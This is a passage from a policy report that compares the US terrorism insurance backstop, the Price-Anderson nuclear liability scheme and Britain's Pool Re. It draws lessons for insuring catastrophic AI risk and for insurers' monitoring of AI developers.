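Private reinsurance for the most extreme attacks seems to be scarce mainly because reinsurers don't want the risk, not because the government competes with them. Workers' compensation insurers have to cover NBCR injuries and pay their deductibles and co-pay shares themselves. They have an obvious use for private reinsurance of those amounts, which the government doesn't reinsure, yet reinsurers are reluctant to provide it.

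The program hasn't overcome insurers' reluctance either, partly because it leaves them exposed to large losses. In 2014, 179 insurers with about a fifth of the market had deductibles larger than 20 percent of their surplus (assets minus liabilities). The rating agency A.M. Best treats terrorism exposure above 20 percent of surplus as a warning sign. The Federal Insurance Office suggests that insurers might cover more NBCR risk if the government took a larger share of it, though that could cost taxpayers more.

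Insurers would probably see an AI-enabled biological attack or a loss of control over an AI system as more like an NBCR attack than a truck bomb. An AI backstop modeled on the terrorism program might therefore attract private money to cover moderately large AI losses while leaving the worst ones uninsured.

### A market without the program

The American market operated without the program for only about 14 months after September 11, and that period is a poor guide to what would have happened later without it. Insurers had just suffered record losses, and from October 2001 they knew that the White House supported federal help. Anyone thinking of starting a terrorism reinsurer had to consider that the government might soon offer the same product for free.

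Since the program began in 2002, every commercial insurer in the types of insurance it covers has had to take part, so researchers can't compare insurers inside the program with similar ones outside it. Comparing the market before and after 2002 doesn't isolate the program's effect either, because property and casualty insurers' surplus doubled between 2002 and 2012, modeling improved, and no attack on the scale of September 11 followed. Any of these could have brought reinsurers back.

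The periods before the program's expiry dates give some evidence of what the market would be like without it. Terrorism insurance prices rose as the 2005 and 2007 deadlines approached. Before the 2014 deadline, A.M. Best tested how insurers would cope with a large truck bomb if they had no federal help, and asked those that failed for a plan. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, all of them produced plans to reduce their exposure to terrorism. Insurers evidently intended to offer less cover at first if the program expired, but we can't infer from their plans how much new private capacity higher prices would have attracted over the following decade.

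The program lapsed briefly at the start of 2015, before Congress renewed it that January. Even good data on prices and cancellations from those days would mostly reflect how insurers reacted to a political delay. Few investors would fund a new reinsurer while Congress was about to restore free federal cover.

A gradual withdrawal that Congress announced years in advance would be a better test, particularly if it applied to only some types of insurance. Congress did something similar in 2005, when it removed commercial car insurance, burglary insurance and several other types from the program. Researchers could compare terrorism cover in those markets with cover in the markets that stayed in the program. But a terrorist attack would cause much smaller losses for commercial car insurers than for insurers of office towers, so researchers would learn little about the largest losses even from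 this comparison.

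## Did terrorism insurers learn to assess and reduce the risk?

Under the federal terrorism insurance program, insurers have become better at estimating how much a single attack could cost them. They seem to have learned much less about how likely an attack is, and there is little evidence that they have made their clients more secure.

The backstop may not be why terrorism insurers do little monitoring. Building owners have almost no influence over whether terrorists attack, so their insurers would gain little from monitoring them even without a backstop. AI developers have far more control over the risk they create.

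### How insurers model an attack

According to Trout, American insurers reacted little before 2001, even to attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After September 11, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Part of that rise reflected insurers' shortage of capital, but it also suggests that they knew little about the right price.

A market for terrorism models has developed since then. The simplest kind, an accumulation model, adds up everything an insurer covers near a possible target. Suppose an insurer covers 12 office buildings within 300 meters of a train station, for $4 billion in total. It may decide that this is too much to lose to one bomb and turn down a thirteenth building. It needs to know where its clients are to make this decision, but it doesn't need to know how likely a bombing is.

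A deterministic model takes one attack, such as a truck bomb of a given size outside the station, and estimates the damage to each building and the number of people hurt. Engineers understand explosions fairly well, so these estimates can be useful even though few such attacks have happened.

A probabilistic model runs through many possible attacks and gives each one a yearly probability. The insurer's average annual loss is then

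p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

where each L is the insurer's loss from one attack and each p is the chance of that attack in a given year. Engineers can estimate the losses, but the probabilities depend on what terrorists want and are able to do. If the modeler thinks the chance of a $4 billion bombing is 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs $4 million a year to cover it on average. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it needs only $400,000.

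Insurers can learn little from experience about which estimate is right. If an attack of some kind happened once every 50 years on average, there would still be a 62 percent chance of seeing none in 24 years, about as long as the federal program has existed. If it happened once a century, the chance would be 79 percent. Two decades without an attack therefore barely help an insurer choose between these rates, although the higher rate requires twice the premium.

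The Federal Insurance Office, quoting the Reinsurance Association of America, reports that models have improved in recent years but have not undergone "transformational changes." Trout notes that underwriters have great doubts about the models but think they are better than nothing. In 2024 the Treasury and the National Science Foundation invited proposals for a research center to improve the modeling of terrorism and catastrophic cyberattacks. Two proposed centers were still in the planning phase in June 2026.

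Free federal reinsurance may have slowed this work by making better models less valuable to insurers, but the probabilities would be hard to estimate under any scheme. Insurers have become better at reporting where the property they cover is, which takes less guesswork. In their reports to the Treasury, they now assign 96 to 99 percent of their property cover either to one of 26 metropolitan areas or to the rest of the country. Before 2020 they reported a larger share as "unknown." Some of this improvement may just come from practice in filling out the Treasury's forms.

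Ratings also give insurers a reason to track their exposure, independent of the Treasury. A.M. Best uses the 26 areas to judge whether an insurer has taken on too much terrorism risk. An insurer with a poor rating can lose customers even if no attack ever happens, and the government's promise to pay part of the loss doesn't entirely remove that pressure.

### A small charge, or none

Policies that account for about 31 percent of premiums include terrorism cover at no extra charge. Where insurers charge for it, that charge averaged between 2.3 and 2.8 percent of the total premium from 2023 to 2025, and the Federal Insurance Office found similar figures in earlier years.

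These amounts are too small to pay for much monitoring of individual clients. Suppose a wholesaler pays $20,000 a year to insure its warehouse, of which 2.5 percent, or $500, is for terrorism. A visit from a security engineer would cost more than that. If the insurer offered a 10 percent discount on the terrorism charge for better locks and barriers, the wholesaler would save $50 a year, far too little to pay for them.

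An insurer may assess the risk of terrorism and still charge little for cover, because most warehouses are unlikely targets. Free cover also differs somewhat from what it was before 2001, since an insurer may now include terrorism at no charge in a small town but limit how much it covers in downtown Manhattan. An insurer that does this is monitoring its own portfolio, though not its clients.

Prices vary with risk to some extent. In 2025, the average charge for terrorism cover was between 1 and 1.5 percent of the premium in the cheapest states and 3 percent or more in the most expensive. Places of worship paid about 3.6 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for all clients. Both figures include policies with free cover. State laws on insurance rates may also affect what insurers charge, so some of the variation may not reflect their view of the risk.

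The difference is much larger for clients that buy a separate policy covering only terrorism, usually because their property or business is a more likely target. These clients paid an average of $554 for each $1 million of cover in 2025, about 20 times the $27 that others paid for terrorism cover within a broader policy. Insurers can evidently tell an obvious target from an ordinary building, but it is less clear whether they can tell a well-protected target from a poorly protected one, or charge them differently if they can.

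Some of these separate policies fall outside the federal program, so the government covers none of the insurer's losses on them. If the backstop makes insurers careless, they should assess clients more thoroughly for these policies than for the ones the program supports. The average policy outside the program cost $54,731 in 2025, compared with $45,044 for one inside it. But the Federal Insurance Office can't tell whether the lack of federal support explains the higher price, partly because it doesn't collect data on how much cover the policies outside the program provide. If it collected that data and asked insurers about inspections and security requirements, researchers could make a rare direct comparison of monitoring with and without a backstop. They would still have to allow for differences between the clients who choose each kind of policy.

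### The yearly exercise

The program also makes insurers collect information for the Treasury's annual data calls. They must report how much terrorism cover they sell, where and at what price, and how much reinsurance they buy. A private company gathers the answers and passes them on in combined or anonymous form.

All but the small insurers must also estimate what an imaginary attack would cost them. The Treasury specifies the place, the property damage and the number of people killed and injured. Each insurer works out which of its policies would pay, then divides the loss among itself, its reinsurers and the government. The 2025 scenario was an attack in Newark, New Jersey. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the 2026 scenario, in which terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider.

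| Who would pay | Newark | Ashburn |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, including captives | $0.9 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Private reinsurers | $0.3 billion | $4.1 billion |
| The federal government, before recovering its money | $0.3 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Total | $1.5 billion | $14.6 billion |

Insurers estimated the cyber losses in the Ashburn scenario at about $12.9 billion, roughly eight times the cost of the damaged buildings and injured workers. An insurer that mapped only its clients' buildings around the data centers would have missed most of its exposure.

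In the Newark exercise, captives would have received $276 million of the $281 million in federal payments, although they collect only 5 percent of the premiums in the program. An insurer's deductible depends on its premiums, and captives have very small deductibles. If an AI backstop copied this rule, a developer's captive could benefit in the same way, and the public would start paying before the developer had lost much.

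The Federal Insurance Office has also run its own simulations, using a commercial cyber model and insurers' anonymized data. In one, ransomware spread by itself through a widely used operating system and locked the files on each computer it reached. The estimated losses of 61 insurers averaged $239 million a year, but they were zero at the level expected once in 50 years, $3.3 billion at the once-in-100-years level, and $49.2 billion at the once-in-1,000-years level. The simulation ignored policy exclusions, so insurers might pay less. A flaw in a widely used AI model could produce the same pattern of rare but very large losses.

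These exercises show the government who would pay for a disaster, but do little to help anyone prevent one. The Treasury assumes that an attack happens, and insurers estimate its cost. They don't have to say how likely the attack is or what a client could do to reduce the damage.

The attack scenarios also usually leave out liability claims, in which victims sue a company for failing to protect them. The Treasury has asked about these claims only once, in 2020, because insurers find it hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack. By one estimate, liability made up 12 percent of insured losses from September 11. Liability could make up most of the losses for an AI developer's insurer, so an AI version of the exercise would depend on liability estimates, which the terrorism version mostly avoids.

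The terrorism backstop ran for more than 12 years before Congress ordered the annual data collection in 2015. An AI backstop could likewise operate for years without the government learning much from it, unless the law required insurers to report data from the start.

### A data call for AI

Carpenter and colleagues want the US government to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Officials would write a scenario, and insurers would estimate the losses. Security researchers already run war games of AI disasters, but they don't systematically add up the cost, as insurers can. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Lloyd's of London holds its own disaster exercises, but 57 firms took part in 2023, while an estimated 700 or more insurers took part in the Treasury's 2017 data call.

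The authors expect critics to object that AI disasters are too unpredictable, and could trigger one another in ways that no single scenario captures. The authors reply that the damage might still be familiar. Insurers asked about a pandemic or power failure caused by AI could draw on what they know about those with other causes. This seems right for the size of the loss, but it helps less with the probability, which depends on what AI models can do and how well their developers control them.

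As an easier first step, Trout and colleagues suggest that the Federal Insurance Office choose an AI-enabled terrorist attack as the scenario for its existing exercise. They also want risk-modeling companies and researchers to produce AI scenarios that go further than the Treasury's. These would estimate the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years and trace how one failure would spread to many policies.

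An AI exercise could be especially useful where policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. To complete it, an insurer would have to read its older policies and decide whether they would pay for a disaster that nobody considered when writing them. The insurer might then start charging for the risk and asking clients about it, or it might exclude AI, as many insurers excluded terrorism after September 11.

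The government would learn less about frontier developers from the exercise. Hundreds of insurers cover businesses that use AI, but only a handful may cover any one developer, so the Treasury would struggle to publish their combined estimates without revealing each insurer's estimate. Those insurers would also need to know how the developer tests and secures its models, and a government scenario wouldn't give them access to that information.

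The proposal doesn't require the government to pay for AI losses. Congress could order insurers to take part without creating a backstop, and so get much of the information without weakening anyone's incentive to be careful. A backstop would make participation easier to justify, though, because insurers would get something in return.

### Did insurers make buildings safer?

An insurer could charge less for a building with strong barriers and trained guards, or refuse to cover one without them. It is hard to tell how often terrorism insurers do either. The law requires the Treasury to collect information including premiums, prices, locations and reinsurance, but not security measures or discounts for them. The Treasury may add questions of its own.

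The available evidence suggests that insurers mostly set prices by group of clients. Trout finds signs that terrorism insurers charge different industries different prices. A hotel might therefore pay more than a warehouse, but it wouldn't pay less for protecting its entrance. Cyber insurers have the same weakness, since they also base premiums largely on industry, even though they have no general federal backstop.

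Participants in the AI debate have offered little evidence that the program made people careless. Trout and colleagues' footnote on moral hazard relies on a 2011 article by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky about government intervention in the market for corporate terrorism insurance, but it doesn't specify who became careless. Owners might have spent less on security because their insurance was cheap, or insurers might have covered too many buildings in one district because the government would pay most of a very large loss.

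If insurers concentrated their policies in one area, an attack there would cost the public more, but the buildings would be no easier to attack. If owners neglected security, the attack itself might do more harm. A study that found insurers concentrating their policies would show that the backstop had weakened their control over their own exposure, but not that they had stopped asking clients to be careful, particularly if they had rarely asked before.

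### Why a developer is different from a building owner

Suppose an insurer covers a $500 million office tower and thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that terrorists will destroy it. Better barriers and stronger windows would reduce the expected damage by a fifth. (These figures are invented.) If the insurer bore the whole loss, these measures would save it an average of $1,000 a year, which is less than an inspection costs. The insurer therefore wouldn't inspect the tower with or without a federal backstop. A large insurer's deductible under the backstop might be more than $1 billion, so the government wouldn't pay for any of this loss unless the same attack also hit the insurer's other clients.

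In the earlier AI example, by contrast, the backstop cut the yearly value of monitoring a developer from $20 million to $5.6 million. A backstop can do much more damage there because there is more valuable monitoring to lose. Even if researchers proved that the federal terrorism insurance program had not reduced monitoring of buildings, a similar program could therefore still reduce monitoring of AI developers.

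The backstop isn't to blame for terrorism insurers' lack of monitoring. Terrorists choose their targets, so protecting one building may only send them to another. That does little for the public or for an insurer that covers both buildings. By contrast, a developer that fixes a dangerous flaw in its model doesn't push the flaw onto a competitor. Its insurer can also question the people who create the risk, which a terrorism insurer can't do.

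The comparison with terrorism fits some AI disasters better than others. If criminals use a model to help them build a biological weapon, the developer doesn't control their intentions, and its insurer would find the chance of an attack almost as hard to estimate as a terrorism insurer does. But the developer still decides what the model will help with, who can use it and how closely to watch for misuse. If a model escapes its developer's control with no attacker involved, the comparison with a building owner mostly fails.

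Trout and colleagues also call terrorism an imperfect analogy, but for a different reason. The American economy now depends heavily on investment in AI, so a disaster that destroyed confidence in the technology could hurt even insurers that had never covered it, by lowering the value of the shares and bonds they own. A backstop that paid only claims would leave insurers with those investment losses, so they might still have some reason to prevent a disaster. But the losses would be spread across the whole industry, so no single insurer would have much reason to pay for inspecting a developer on everyone else's behalf.

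## Why nuclear insurers inspect plants under a federal liability scheme

The operator of a nuclear plant has a lot of control over the risk, unlike the owner of a building that terrorists might attack, and American nuclear insurers do send engineers to inspect plants. These insurers work under a federal scheme, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The industry therefore looks like proof that private monitoring can continue under a public backstop. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines.

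But the Act commits almost no public money to accidents at large reactors. Private insurers pay first, then all the operators together, and after that the operators' liability ends. The insurers that inspect plants bear losses themselves, so their inspections are weak evidence of how insurers behave when the state pays.

### Who pays after an accident

Each site with a large reactor must carry as much liability insurance as private companies will sell on reasonable terms, currently $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller. It charges about $1.5 million a year for an average site, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants.

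If an accident causes more than $500 million in damage to the public, every operator owes a retrospective assessment of up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The scheme includes 95 reactors, so the assessments can raise about $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can bring the total to $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

An accident at one reactor that did $20 billion of damage would be paid for like this:

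| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Above $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | $3.7 billion |
| $15.5 billion to $16.3 billion | All operators, through the surcharge | $0.8 billion |
| $500 million to $15.5 billion | All operators, through assessments | $15 billion |
| The first $500 million | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million |

The owner of the failed reactor pays the same assessment as everyone else. Operators owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so paying the full assessment would take more than six years.

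No American accident has triggered the assessments. The worst accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half the $140 million of cover then available.

### What the government promises

Summaries of the Act differ on who pays for damages above $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service writes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "indemnifies" operators against damages above the limit, which suggests that the government would pay. But the law itself, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, caps what operators of large reactors owe and commits Congress to reviewing the accident and taking "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully. The President must propose compensation plans and ways to fund them. Congress could use taxpayers'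 money or impose a new charge on the nuclear industry, but victims have no guaranteed payment until it decides.

The Act does contain a real federal indemnity, but it shrinks as private cover grows. In millions of dollars, the government promises

500 − (required private cover − 60)

for any operator that must carry between $60 million and $560 million of cover. An operator with $60 million gets a federal promise of $500 million, one with $300 million gets $260 million, and one with $560 million gets nothing. Assessments count as private cover, so large reactors passed that point long ago. By 1987 their insurance and assessments together came to about $660 million.

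The federal government still covers some damages from reactors too small to join the assessment scheme. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, for example, would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay further damages until the total reached $560 million. The government can also guarantee large operators' assessments if they can't pay on time, though it can then recover the money from them.

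The Department of Energy's contractors have much more federal protection, and their coverage is the part of the Act that most resembles a generous public backstop. The department can cover their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion for an accident in the United States. A private insurer would then have nothing to lose and no reason to inspect. The law relies instead on government penalties for safety violations, including criminal penalties for contractors' employees and directors.

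### Who inspects the plants

American Nuclear Insurers shares its inspection findings and recommendations with plant operators and uses the findings to give each site an engineering rating that affects its premium. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reported that the rating depended on factors such as radiation exposure, the plant's record with regulators and the condition of the containment structure. The rating could cut the premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent.

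If the same range applied to today's average premium of $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, the best-rated plant would pay $550,000 a year less than the worst. A plant could lose more than that from a single day's outage. In 2012, wholesale electricity often sold for about $50 per megawatt-hour and cost a nuclear plant about $15 to produce, so a 1,000-megawatt reactor lost about $840,000 for each day it was shut down.

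Nuclear insurers have other advantages, though. Unlike a cyber insurer's client, a nuclear operator must buy liability cover and can buy it from only one pool. Because that pool insures every plant, it also keeps the benefit of any safety advice that spreads through the industry.

A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual of plant operators that covers damage to their own property. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring each site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance to pay for making a damaged reactor safe and cleaning up. Only the mutual now provides this cover.

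The mutual requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded in December 1979. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, report that the institute had reviewed plants more than 1,200 times by 2010, about once every two years for each plant. Once a year it gathers the chief executives and shows them each company's grade, a practice one executive called "management by embarrassment."

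The institute can't close a plant, but it can put pressure on managers who ignore it. In the 1980s it repeatedly found serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. The institute's president wrote to the company's chief executive and met with him, but a later review still found many problems. The institute then formed an industry panel, which harshly criticized the company's senior managers. The company's board pushed them into early retirement, and their successors made the changes the institute wanted.

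The institute originally sent its reports to the whole industry, but the reviewers softened their criticism because executives worried about who might read it. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive says discussions have become more candid. However, other operators and the public learn less about individual plants.

It is less clear how much the institute's grades affect insurance prices. Trout reports that the liability insurers' ratings correlate with the institute's safety index, and Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, also finds that premiums are related to measures of safety. But the insurers and the institute look at the same plants, so their judgments would probably agree even if neither used the other's. The clearest link between insurance and the institute is the mutual's membership rule, which makes it hard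 for an operator to refuse the institute's reviews.

### Why operators police one another

An operator can owe $158 million for each reactor it owns after an accident at another company's plant. Suppose, using invented odds, that one badly run reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to require the full assessment, and that outside inspections would halve that chance. The inspections would then reduce an operator's expected assessments by $79,000 a year per reactor. Few operators would pay for them alone, but the savings across all 95 reactors would total $7.5 million a year, so operators have good reason to share the cost of an inspection body.

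Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that operators realized after Three Mile Island that the Act had made them one another's insurers, and that they immediately set up the institute in response.

The dates don't support this very well. As late as 1987, eight years after the institute opened, the maximum assessment was only $5 million per reactor. At that maximum, the inspections in the example would have been worth $2,500 a year for each reactor. Other operators had paid no assessments for Three Mile Island.

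Plant owners had more to fear from losing the whole industry. Utilities could generate electricity in other ways, so another accident might have led the public and politicians to shut every nuclear plant. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," one chief executive told the others at the time. This danger would have existed without the Act. Today's much larger assessments add to the pressure but probably didn't create it.

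Equal assessments also do little to reward an operator for making its own plant safer. Dubin and Rothwell modeled how long a utility would wait to install a safety system that regulators had ordered without setting a deadline. They assumed the system would cost up to $17 million and lower the reactor's yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 percent to 0.027 percent. The utility waited 3.81 years with a $5 million assessment and 3.58 years with a $65 million assessment. But the wait fell to 1.65 years if utilities that installed the system owed 30 percent less after an accident anywhere in the industry.

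This is because a single reactor adds so little to the industry's total risk. By installing the system, the utility saves 0.003 percent of $65 million, or about $2,000 a year, in expected assessments. The $19.5 million discount is worth far more, about $585,000 a year, because with 100 reactors there is about a 3 percent chance each year that one of them has an accident. These figures come from a simulation, and real utilities may not calculate so carefully. Congress has since raised the assessments but kept them equal, apart from allowances for financial hardship.

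### One accident in 400 years, or in 20,000?

Trout argues that nuclear insurers judged the risk better than the government did. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The leading government-commissioned estimate, from 1975, was once in 20,000. Trout adds that a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

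*Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), the 1981 study, was mainly about how utilities could jointly guarantee the money to dismantle old plants. Outside analysts therefore inferred the figure of 1 in 400 from prices; it was not the insurers' forecast.

Such inferences depend heavily on their assumptions, as a similar calculation by Dubin and Rothwell shows. The average premium in the 1980s was about $800,000 a year. If 60 percent of that went on administration, $320,000 was left for claims. If a major release of radiation would cost the insurers $35 million on average, the premium implies a yearly chance of

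$320,000 ÷ $35 million ≈ 0.9 percent

or about 1 in 110. But if the accident would use up the whole $160 million policy, the same premium implies a chance of 1 in 500. Dubin and Rothwell caution that the insurance may simply have been very expensive to run. Insurers also tend to charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so a high price doesn't have to mean that they expect an accident.

The comparison with the government is a little unfair too. By 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had raised its own estimate to 0.03 percent a year, or about 1 in 3,300. Chernick and colleagues also published more than two years after Three Mile Island, when everyone had reason to be more pessimistic than in 1975.

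At the insurers' figure of 1 in 400, a country with 100 reactors should have a serious accident about every four years, but Taylor and Wolak count no major accident in the United States in the three decades after Three Mile Island. Either the plants became much safer or the figure was too high. The insurers were probably right to be more cautious than the 1975 report, but that doesn't show they could measure the risk precisely.

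To deal with uncertainty about future claims, the nuclear insurers' pool collects a cautious premium and returns part of it about ten years later if the industry's claims have been low. In 1983, it refunded 37 percent of what operators had paid in 1973.

### What else explains the inspections?

The liability insurers would have reason to inspect plants even if the Act didn't limit operators' liability. With or without the limit, they pay the first $500 million, with no government share, and nothing above it. An inspection that prevents an accident costing $500 million or more therefore saves them the full $500 million.

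The Act may still have brought these insurers into the market. Trout writes that utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers pooled their money once the Act had clarified who was liable and capped the amount. This is an unusual kind of crowding in, because the Act helped create the industry that the insurers now inspect, whereas AI developers have already built theirs without such a law. Trout also notes that, after inflation, the private pool offers no more cover than it did in 1957.

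Operators and the mutual that insures their property also have a strong reason to prevent accidents, because operators can suffer large losses themselves. Cleaning up Three Mile Island was expected to cost about $1 billion, 14 times what the insurers paid for harm to the public. The owner also had to arrange $412 million of credit to buy replacement electricity, and state regulators stopped it from earning a return on the plant. By contrast, an AI developer whose model helped someone make a biological weapon might suffer no physical damage.

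Federal regulation matters at least as much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion when Taylor and Wolak wrote, and it can shut a plant down. The insurers use a plant's regulatory record in their ratings. Utilities take the institute's warnings more seriously because the Commission might act on them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* describes a case in which the institute's warnings were ignored and it shared them with the Commission as well as the utility's board. However, Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the institute's success to chief executives' involvement and tough private reviews, not to federal authority.

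American reactors became more reliable. They produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and about 91 percent in 2010, and they had fewer unplanned shutdowns after Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak give the institute much of the credit, but they also credit mergers that put more plants under experienced operators and electricity pricing that rewarded plants for staying open. Nobody has separated the insurers' contribution from the rest.

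### Is the liability limit a subsidy?

Critics say the liability limit lets operators avoid paying for the worst accidents. A 2002 article in Regulation, the Cato Institute's magazine, calls it an implicit subsidy. Supporters reply that the scheme guarantees victims a large sum quickly and has so far cost taxpayers little.

A simple estimate of the subsidy is the damage above the liability limit multiplied by the annual chance of an accident that large. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, which leaves at least $42 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident at a three-reactor site were 1 in 100,000 a year, the limit would be worth about $420,000 a year to the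 operator. At 1 in 10,000, it would be worth about $4.2 million a year, nearly three times the average site's liability premium.

Nobody knows which probability is more accurate, so published estimates of the subsidy are open to dispute. Horst, in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, sets out to correct earlier work on its size and effects. The simple method also overstates the benefit to an operator that would go bankrupt long before paying $90 billion, because bankruptcy would already provide part of the protection that the method credits to the liability limit.

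### Would this work for AI developers?

A single pool that insured every frontier developer could have some of the nuclear insurers' strengths. If the law made the cover compulsory, developers couldn't escape inspection by switching to a more lenient insurer. Nuclear law puts liability for an accident on the plant's operator, and other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Similar rules for AI catastrophes would protect the insurers of thousands of other businesses from claims over one model's failure, and concentrate the losses on the insurers best placed to inspect its developer.

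If only five AI developers had to raise the same $15 billion through retrospective assessments, each would owe $3 billion, whereas the nuclear scheme charges up to $158 million per reactor. A developer would bear a fifth of the damage its own model caused above the insurance layer, compared with about 1 percent per reactor, so it would have much more reason to be careful and to watch the other four. But if one of the five went bankrupt, a fifth of the money would be missing. An AI disaster could also frighten investors away from all five when they needed money to pay the assessments.

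AI developers might resist letting competitors' experts examine their work, because they compete for the same customers and much of their value lies in methods they keep secret. When the nuclear industry set up its institute, utilities mostly served their own regions at regulated prices, so they lost little by sharing what they knew.

AI developers may also be less afraid than nuclear operators of being shut down together. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking, where firms had less reason to restrain one another because governments considered the industry essential. AI developers could be in a position more like that of banks if enough of the economy comes to depend on their models.

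Inspectors of AI developers would also have to work much faster. A reactor may run for 60 years, and a review every two years can still describe it fairly well. Trout and colleagues say that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 64-fold between reviews two years apart.

The license is the hardest part of the nuclear scheme to copy for AI. An operator needs one to run a reactor, and the government makes buying insurance and joining the assessment scheme conditions of holding it. If the government has to guarantee an operator's assessment, it can make the operator agree to lose its license if it doesn't repay. No American agency licenses AI developers, and the FRONTIER Act would license only the developers' outside verifiers. A developer that refused to admit inspectors or pay its share could keep training models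 unless Congress gave someone the power to stop it.

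## What British terrorism cover and US flood and hurricane schemes show

Britain's terrorism scheme charges for public cover and deliberately hands risk back to private companies. We can learn little about either practice from the US terrorism program, which charges insurers nothing in advance, or from the nuclear scheme, which puts almost no public money behind large reactors. The US flood program sold much of its cover below cost for decades before raising its prices, and Florida has expanded and shrunk its public hurricane cover more than once.

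### Britain charges for its guarantee

By 1993, after a series of IRA bombings, businesses in Britain's major cities could no longer get buildings insurance. Insurers and the government responded by creating Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures its members' terrorism losses. If Pool Re runs out of money, the Treasury will lend it as much as it needs.

Pool Re pays the Treasury for this promise each year with half of the premiums it collects from insurers and a quarter of its surplus. According to Pool Re (2026), these payments came to £233.1 million in the year to March 2026. The Treasury has received £2.37 billion since 2001 and has never had to pay for an attack. Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 attacks from its own resources.

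Claims after a very large attack would use up these sources of money in turn, starting at the bottom:

| Source of money | Amount in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treasury loan | Unlimited |
| Premiums the Treasury has already received | £2.37 billion |
| The rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99 billion |
| Private reinsurers | £2.75 billion |
| Investors in a catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion |
| The first part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45 billion |
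| Member insurers | £0.45 billion |

Pool Re would need the loan only after about £13 billion of losses. Of the attacks in Britain that Jaffee and Russell list, the most expensive was a 1990s bombing near London's NatWest Tower, which cost insurers about $1 billion in 2005 dollars.

### Handing risk back

In return for the guarantee, Pool Re has to look for ways to move risk to private companies, such as buying reinsurance. Its private cover grew from £2.1 billion in 2018 to £2.3 billion in 2019 (Insurance Journal, 2019), and from £2.4 billion to £2.75 billion in March 2025 (Pool Re, 2025). Gallin (2026), in *Pool Re finalises renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement*, reports that 65 reinsurers renewed the same amount for three years in March 2026, at a risk-adjusted price 14 percent lower than before.

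The reinsurance cost Pool Re £52.2 million in the year to March 2026, or about 1.9 percent of the amount covered. The cover includes nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, for which American insurers struggle to find private reinsurance in big cities. Reinsurers may be more willing in Britain because Pool Re offers each of them a small, capped share of a national pool (£42 million on average). But this arrangement gives no single reinsurer much reason to study the buildings or press for better security.

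Catastrophe bond investors also cover some of Pool Re's risk. Its first bond raised £75 million in 2019. Wells (2026), in *Pool Re lifts ILS protection to £200m with latest cat bond*, reports that Pool Re issued its fourth in March 2026, for £100 million, at a spread of 5.5 percent a year. This bond and an earlier one that is still running now provide £200 million of cover. That is more than other terrorism pools have raised, but tiny compared with the £2.3 trillion of property and business income that Pool Re reinsures.

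Pool Re's members have also kept more of the risk. The amount they bear before Pool Re pays rose from £275 million to £452 million in April 2025, then to £536 million a year later. The first increase may be smaller than it looks, because the £275 million seems to be a per-attack limit, while the new contracts count a whole year's losses. In 2019, members bore up to £250 million per attack or £410 million per year. The second increase is between two annual figures, and members chose it.

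Charging for cover probably encouraged British insurers to keep more risk. An insurer that does so needs less cover from Pool Re and presumably pays less. An American insurer would gain nothing by asking for a larger deductible, because the federal cover above it is free. Cheap private reinsurance may also have made Pool Re's members more willing to keep risk, so we can't attribute the whole increase to Pool Re's prices.

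Charging for cover can also leave many firms uninsured. About 95 percent of Britain's small and medium-sized businesses have no terrorism insurance. Many don't realize that their standard policy excludes it, but Pool Re's chief underwriter says the main obstacle has been price. Since April 2026, Pool Re has given insurers a discount if they include terrorism in small firms' policies at little or no extra charge. The aim is to spread cover by making it look free to the customer, much as some American insurers do.

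### Who learned to assess the risk?

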